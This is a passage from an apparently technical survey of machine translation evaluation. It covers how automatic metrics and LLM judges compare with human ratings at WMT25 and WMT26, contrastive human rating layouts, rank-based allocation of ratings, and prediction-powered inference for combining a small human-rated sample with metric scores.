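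The thresholds are only a rough guide. Hardly any of the systems were large language models, and newer systems are harder to rank. The default COMET model agreed with the raters on 81.5% of the pairs from 2019 to 2021 but on only 71.1% of those from 2022 and 2023. Its 70% at WMT25 suggests agreement has not recovered. A gap of 0.94 points may therefore be weaker evidence today than the table suggests. Kocmi and colleagues also warn against rejecting a result just because its gap falls below a threshold.

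A high p-value doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, since the test set may be too small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses one to check whether scores change with the coherence of a translated document. For human ESA ratings, the test ruled out a difference of more than 3 points between the versions compared, and 14 automatic metrics gave the same result with margins suited to their scales. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because a wide enough margin would make any two systems equivalent.

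## Human evaluation and how much of it is needed

The checks in the last section mostly find plainly broken outputs. Judging a fluent, complete output usually takes a person who understands both the source and the output. Because human ratings are noisy and slow to collect, an evaluator has to decide which outputs to have rated and how many ratings are enough.

### Errors that people catch

WMT26 is a useful test because its human raters had information that the metrics lacked. Under the plan from WMT (2026), raters would judge spoken material against the original video, while the transcripts would come from a speech recogniser and contain errors. Each text also came with instructions, such as using a formal voice or following a glossary. Ignoring these counted as an error, but COMET has no input for them.

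Kanojia and colleagues entered their pseudo-references in WMT26 as if they were a system, and later analysed the ratings. They had chosen the translations mainly with MetricX, so the results show how the metric and the raters judged the same set:

| Domain | Documents rated | Segments rated | MetricX error points | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 72 | 1,825 | 2.6 | 86.8 |
| Fact-checking | 6 | 32 | 5.3 | 85.2 |
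| News | 179 | 2,130 | 8.8 | 82.6 |
| Education | 10 | 33 | 4.3 | 81.8 |
| Social media | 509 | 2,130 | 8.1 | 68.5 |
| Spoken | 1,516 | 1,516 | 2.0 | 63.2 |

The spoken translations had the best MetricX score of the six groups but the worst human score. The MetricX figures also cover some documents that nobody rated.

Length explains part of this reversal. MetricX scored each utterance separately, about eight per document, while people gave one score to the whole clip, and a shorter text has less room for errors.

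Comparing translations of the same segments gives stronger evidence. For 931 spoken segments, the selection method chose a translation by an open model, usually one specialised in translation, although GPT-5.5 and Gemini had also supplied candidates. On a 100-point scale, people scored the chosen translations 23.5 to 25.5 points below those of the six strongest systems in the competition. Where the method chose a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, it matched or beat all six. The metric used for selection therefore failed to detect a loss of about 24 points.

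LLM judges have weaknesses too. WMT26 included two kinds of human translation, one written from scratch and one made by correcting machine output (post-editing). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scored translations without a reference. It gave post-edited translations an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, but those written from scratch averaged only 13.3. The paper suggests that the judge may give higher scores to polished text, or to translations that follow the structure of the source, as post-edited text tends to.

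The human ratings support the second explanation. In the analysis by Kanojia and colleagues, translations from scratch had the highest average rating. That average covers only some language pairs, so it is fairer to compare both translations from scratch and post-edited translations with the pseudo-references. On shared segments, translations from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the pseudo-references (83.7 to 78.0), and post-edited translations scored 5.8 points higher (80.5 to 74.7). People apparently considered the two kinds of translation about equally good, while the LLM judge ranked them 12 places apart.

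Metrics also mark errors that people don't. On WMT25 translations, xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, compared with 0.72 for a human rater. It often labeled errors major or critical when people considered them minor. The number of errors people marked correlated at −0.69 with their overall scores, but the number xCOMET marked correlated at only −0.14. Someone who corrected everything xCOMET flagged would spend most of their time on text that readers accept.

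Some errors that people notice are regular enough for software to count. In Hearing to Translate, their comparison of speech translation systems, Papi and colleagues measured the share of names and technical terms that appeared in the translation exactly as in a reference list. They also calculated how much quality falls under difficult conditions:

gap = 100 × (score in condition A − score in condition B) / score in condition A

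A system with an xCOMET score of 80 on clean audio and 72 on noisy audio has a relative gap of 10%. Such measures are more informative than one overall average, but people must check them too. Exact matching rejects legitimate variants of a name, and a gap based on xCOMET is distorted by any error that xCOMET makes more often in one condition.

### Agreement on systems and on single outputs

Automatic scores agree with human raters much better on whole systems than on single outputs. In the WMT25 evaluation task described in the first section, the GPT-4.1 judge ranked 85% of system pairs the same way people did. No metric in those averages reached 56% on pairs of single translations, where the calculation also counts ties.

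Kanojia and colleagues tested three reference-free metrics on 25,824 of the rated WMT25 translations, from 37 systems in seven language pairs:

| Metric | Kendall's tau, systems | Agreement on pairs of translations |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.17 | 56.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.12 | 55.9% |

Guessing would give a tau of 0 and an agreement of 50%. Without ties, a tau of 0.29 means the metric orders about 65% of system pairs correctly, so these three fell well short of the LLM judge. Several of the systems had been tuned with these or similar metrics, which probably lowered the agreement.

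Over a large pool of candidate translations for WMT26, the three metrics correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.87, far more than they did with human judgments. Kanojia and colleagues explain that the metrics agree because they all separate usable translations from broken ones. This agreement is little help in choosing the better of two usable translations, the comparison most evaluators now need. *North Small Translate* describes the older WMT24++ test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems, which leaves few obvious errors for a metric to find.

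WMT26 tested automatic metrics again and planned to rank them by their correlation with human scores, for single segments and for whole test sets. The findings paper, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, has the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". If that is right, a team may not need an expensive judge. But a small judge can perform about as well as a large one and still be too unreliable to replace human raters.

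### Rating several translations at once

Contrastive ESA shows a rater several translations of the same document side by side, whereas standard ESA shows one at a time. The rater marks minor and major errors in each translation, then scores it from 0 to 100 in steps of five. According to the written score descriptions, a translation at 85 or above needs little or no proofreading, one at 45 to 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs to be retranslated.

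Unlike a method that only asks which translation is better, this one produces scores that an evaluator can simply average. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on English-to-Japanese translations by nine systems and a human translator, using 97 segments and professional translators as raters:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between two raters | Difference when one rater repeats |
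|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

The last two columns give the average difference in score for the same translation. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations, which took 31% less time than showing one and gave the closest agreement between raters. Raters save time because they read the source once and can look for the same mistake in every version.

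Part of the saving may not be real, however, because raters also marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on screen. The time per marked error fell only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The study doesn't show whether raters spent less time on unimportant details or overlooked real errors.

Raters might also score a translation lower when they see it beside a good one. Zouhar and colleagues compared scores for the same translation shown beside stronger and weaker ones, and found that the stronger ones lowered its score by 0.2 to 1.4 points. This effect is small, and choosing the accompanying translations at random spreads it evenly across the systems.

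Scores from different layouts are not comparable. Laniqo, the weakest system, averaged 58.0 when raters saw one translation at a time and 64.5 when they saw three. An evaluator who changes the layout between two rounds of testing could mistake the difference for an improvement in the system.

### Rating every system at WMT26

The WMT26 organisers planned to have people rate all systems contrastively, except obviously broken entries, with weaker systems receiving fewer ratings as the evaluation went on. They also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking, which had favoured several tuned systems the year before. A system with a poor metric score could therefore still earn good ratings from people.

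Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, explain the idea behind this sampling. Every system first gets a few ratings, five in their tests. After that, the chance that a system gets the next rating depends on its current rank. In the simplest version, the chance is proportional to 1/rank, so the second system gets half as many ratings as the first and the third gets a third as many. With four systems and 1,000 ratings, the result is roughly this:

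| Current rank | Equal sampling | Sampling by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 480 |
| 2 | 250 | 240 |
| 3 | 250 | 160 |
| 4 | 250 | 120 |

A system that rates poorly at first can recover, because every system always has some chance of being rated again. However, the ranking is less certain at the bottom, which matters little to someone looking for the best system but a lot to the developer of a weak one.

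The researchers simulated the method on about 290,000 ratings from WMT23 to WMT25. They measured agreement with the full ranking using a version of Kendall's tau that weights mistakes near the top more heavily. Averaged over different budgets, agreement was 0.924 with equal sampling and 0.951 with sampling by rank. The improvement is modest, and part of it comes from the choice of measure, since both the sampling and the weighted tau emphasise the top systems.

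Sampling by rank can misrank systems if raters see the easy items first. Suppose system A scores 90 on easy items and 60 on hard ones, while system B is worse on both, scoring 85 and 55. If A is rated on both kinds equally but B only on the easy items, A averages 75 and B averages 85. In the simulation, putting easy items first lowered the agreement of sampling by rank from 0.951 to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal sampling in the same order.

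A simple model reduces the problem:

score = quality of the system + difficulty of the item + random error

The software estimates the first two terms from the existing ratings and uses them to fill in the missing scores. In the example, it would predict 55 for B on the hard items and put A ahead again. With this correction, agreement recovered to 0.903 when raters started with easy items and reached 0.962 when they started with items that were difficult for the time they took.

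A remaining risk is that raters become stricter as the evaluation goes on and they see more and more good translations. With contrastive rating, the best systems would also appear more often beside other strong systems, which slightly lowers their scores.

### What the WMT26 ratings show

The data that WMT26 released cover 48 systems and contain 561,481 marked errors. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the rankings for 44 of these systems and found that a seemingly minor choice, whether to average over segments or over documents, moves some of them a long way:

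| Entry | Rank by segment average | Rank by document average |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Human post-editing | 8 | 2 |
| Pseudo-references | 13 | 20 |

The cause is how WMT26 divided its documents into segments. Raters scored a whole spoken clip as one segment, while a software document could have up to 37. Spoken material therefore makes up 20% of the rated pseudo-reference segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging over documents gives much more weight to the spoken clips, on which the pseudo-references did badly, than averaging over segments does.

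Both averages are valid, as are the pooled and averaged word error rates described earlier. The segment average would matter more to someone translating software, and the document average to someone captioning videos. The evaluator should choose one before seeing the ratings, or publish both.

Human translation from scratch ranked first either way, but machine translation often came close. On 295 software segments, raters found no clear difference between the pseudo-references and the translations from scratch (0.3 points, give or take about 3). On 267 spoken segments, the human translations scored 14.3 points higher. So whether machine translation is as good as human translation depends heavily on the material.

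### Objections to relying on people

Human evaluation costs little compared with developing a translation system or choosing the wrong one, although cost is the most common objection to it. If two systems each translate 500 segments, rating all 1,000 translations takes about 22 hours at the speed measured when raters see one translation at a time, and 15 hours when they see both on screen. An automatic metric takes minutes. Most evaluators don't need to repeat the human ratings every week, because they can use metrics to compare versions during development and save the ratings for the final decision.

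Two professionals differed by 17 points on average even in the best contrastive layout, and a rater who scored the same translation twice differed from their own first score by 10.5 points. Much of the disagreement between raters therefore comes from inconsistency in each person's scoring rather than from differences of opinion, so any single human score is only a rough guide.

Averages are much more reliable. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a typical difference of 17 points between raters means that each score has a random error of about 15 points. The error in a system's average falls to about 1.5 points over 97 segments and 0.7 over 500. This assumes that the errors are independent, which isn't true if a strict rater lowers every score, but that does little harm if the same person rates all the systems on the same items.

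In the English-to-Japanese study, ratings on 97 segments were enough to identify a weak system but not to choose between two excellent ones. Laniqo came last in all four layouts, far behind the leaders. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were never more than 0.8 points apart, and they swapped places in one layout. The human translation ranked between third and fifth, depending on the layout.

People also miss errors. In a smaller test with three systems and a human translation, Zouhar and colleagues compared standard ESA with a version of contrastive ESA that showed only one translation. The new version had clearer instructions, a tutorial and a described scale. Raters using it marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, and the difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Standard ratings had evidently left many errors unmarked, and better instructions helped raters find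 some of them while taking only 11% longer.

For small languages, the main difficulty is finding raters. The Fongbe study described earlier had human ratings for only 50 sentences per system, and mu-bench had only one rater for each language, even the large ones.

WMT26 shows that specialist institutions can help organisers do better. Its plan included Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, and its partners for test translations and human ratings included a Ladin cultural institute and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage. Ratings of the pseudo-references covered only 25 documents for simplified Chinese and 28 for traditional Chinese, but all 198 for Armenian, a much smaller language. For the five language pairs with the least coverage, the margins of error were two to four times as wide as for the rest. Evaluators should therefore check the number of ratings for every language, including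 widely spoken ones.

### Correcting a metric with a small rated sample

An evaluator with a limited budget can combine a few human ratings with many automatic scores. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use a method called prediction-powered inference to compare two systems. People rate both systems on a random sample of items, and the metric scores both on every item.

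For each item, let h be the human score of system A minus that of system B, and let m be the same difference according to the metric. The evaluator wants to know the average of h over all items. The estimate is

estimate = λ × (average m on unrated items) + average of (h − λ × m) on rated items

The first part uses the metric's scores on the many items that nobody has rated. The second part corrects for the difference between the metric's scores and the human ratings. The number λ sets how much weight the metric gets. At λ = 0, only the human ratings are used.

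Suppose λ is 0.5 and the results are as follows (all figures are invented):

| | Rated items | Unrated items |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 100 | 2,000 |
| Average human difference (h) | 2.0 | Unknown |
| Average metric difference (m) | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The estimate is 0.5 × 4.0 + (2.0 − 0.5 × 3.0) = 2.5, which is half a point more than the 2.0-point lead people gave A on the sample. The method raises the estimate because the metric gives A a larger lead on the other items, which suggests that A did worse than usual on the sampled items.

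Suppose the metric unfairly favours A by another 5 points on every item, perhaps because A's developers tuned it to that metric. The metric differences become 8.0 and 9.0, and the estimate is 0.5 × 9.0 + (2.0 − 0.5 × 8.0), which is still 2.5. The bias is added in the first part and subtracted in the second, so it cancels.

The same reasoning shows why the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the evaluator repeated the sampling many times. If the rated items are a random sample, the metric difference has the same expected value on rated and unrated items. Call it E(m). The expected value of the estimate is then

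λ × E(m) + E(h) − λ × E(m) = E(h)

This holds for any fixed λ and for any metric, however poor. A poor metric simply doesn't save any ratings.

### How many ratings a metric saves

The saving depends on how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. With human ratings alone, the variance of the estimate is Var(h)/L, where L is the number of rated items. If there are many more unrated items than rated ones, the first part of the combined estimate hardly varies, and almost all the variance comes from the second part:

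variance = [Var(h) − 2λ × Cov(h, m) + λ² × Var(m)] / L

Here Cov(h, m) is the covariance, which is positive when the human and metric differences tend to rise together. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(h, m)/Var(m), the slope of the line that best predicts h from m. Putting this value into the formula gives

variance = (1 − r²) × Var(h) / L

where r is the correlation between the human and metric differences. The metric therefore reduces the variance by the share r². An evaluator can have the same precision as before with that share fewer ratings.

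With a correlation of 0.6, r² is 0.36, so 320 rated items do the work of 500. The saving is smaller when unrated items are limited, because the first part of the estimate then varies too. These are the numbers of rated items needed to match 500 without a metric:

| Correlation between differences | Unlimited unrated items | 800 unrated items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 480 | 488 |
| 0.4 | 420 | 449 |
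| 0.6 | 320 | 378 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 258 |

Evaluating 320 items instead of 500 would cut the work from about 15 hours to 10, at the speed measured with two translations on screen. A correlation of 0.2 would save only about half an hour.

Many current metrics are probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Kanojia and colleagues tested three metrics on WMT25 and found correlations with human scores of single translations from 0.17 to 0.55, depending on the language pair. If the correlations between differences are similar, the metrics would reduce the number of human ratings needed by between 3% and 30%.

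Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. It ranks metrics more like segment-level tests do, and quite differently from the usual system-level tests. A metric that ranks systems well but scores single translations erratically may therefore save few human ratings. Because the ratio squares the correlation, even a metric that tends to be wrong can help, as long as it is wrong consistently. An evaluator can calculate the ratio from a first batch of ratings before deciding how many more to buy.

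For transcripts, a few repetition loops could eliminate the saving in human evaluation, because even one clip with a word error rate of 4,000% makes Var(m) very large and pushes λ towards zero. Capping each clip's score at 100% before using the method should prevent this without biasing the estimate, which is unbiased for any metric.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong answer

Results calculated without a human-rated sample look precise but are often wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of WMT translations from 2022 to 2024 in which people had rated every item. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 items as the rated sample and 800 as the unrated sample, whose human scores they hid. They then calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference between two systems in 95% of trials.

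With the LLM judge GEMBA and no human ratings, the confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. They were very narrow because they reflected random variation but not bias. Adding more items would narrow them further without bringing them closer to the true difference. With the combined method, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed them a little, and MetricX narrowed them much more.

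"True" here means the average of all the human ratings. The method removes a metric's bias relative to the raters, but the corrected estimate still doesn't account for errors the raters overlook.

The method's most important assumption is that the rated items are a random sample of the material the evaluator cares about. If people rate only news and the unrated items are spoken clips, the correction estimated from news may be wrong for speech, and the WMT26 results above suggest it would be. Segments from the same document are also less independent than the formulas assume, so the intervals may be too narrow unless the evaluator samples whole documents.

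In simulations with few ratings, the standard significance test also found nonexistent differences more often than its nominal 5%. Gao and colleagues offer a safer permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the human and metric differences together and checks how often the flips produce a gap as large as the observed one. This test detects fewer real differences, and it assumes that the differences are symmetric around their average.

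In practice, evaluators have to estimate λ from the same ratings they use for the correction, which can make the results look slightly more certain than they are. Adjusting a judge's instructions until it matches those ratings would be worse, because the sample would no longer show the judge's usual errors. Adjusting the instructions therefore requires a separate set of ratings.

Both systems should translate the same items whenever possible, because rating them on different items raised the variance in nearly every comparison. With human ratings alone, the average increase ranged from 16% to 181%, depending on the set of translations.

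The experiments covered only translation, but the algebra also applies to other tasks. An evaluator could combine BERTScore with human verdicts on answers in the same way, though BERTScore responds so weakly to a wrong answer that this might reduce the number of human ratings needed by almost nothing. The reduction would also be small for languages like Fongbe, where COMET ranked the systems in the wrong order and raters are hardest to find.

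### Choosing what people should check

Estimating a system's quality requires a random sample. The sample can be balanced across types of material if the evaluator knows each type's share. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), experts re-rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT24. The sample included up to nine segments from each news, literary or social media document and the only segment from each of the 111 speech documents. To estimate quality on a different mix of material, an evaluator would have to weight the four types accordingly.

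A small sample can be informative, but it can't rule out a low error rate. If someone checks 100 random answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be too high for a system that answers medical questions, and only a larger sample can rule it out.

To find out why a system fails, evaluators need different items, such as those with the highest and lowest scores and those on which different kinds of metrics disagree. Comparing MetricX with CometKiwi would not have exposed the Russian translations that won when the task called for Kazakh, because both metrics gave them high scores.

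The two kinds of sample must stay separate when someone calculates an error rate. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers. A reviewer reads the 50 with the lowest scores and finds that 20 are wrong, then reads 100 chosen at random from the other 950 and finds that three are wrong. Adding these together gives 23 errors in 150 answers, or 15%. But the 50 worst answers are only 5% of the total, so the correct estimate weights each group by its size:

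(50 × 40% + 950 × 3%) / 1,000 = 4.9%

The simple total is three times too high because the reviewer deliberately looked for errors. Weighting works here because the reviewer recorded how each answer was chosen. Nobody can correct the estimate later from a list of 150 checked answers alone.

Mixing the samples would also bias a prediction-powered estimate. If the rated items are mostly those on which two metrics disagreed, the correction applies the metric's error on its hardest cases to everything else.
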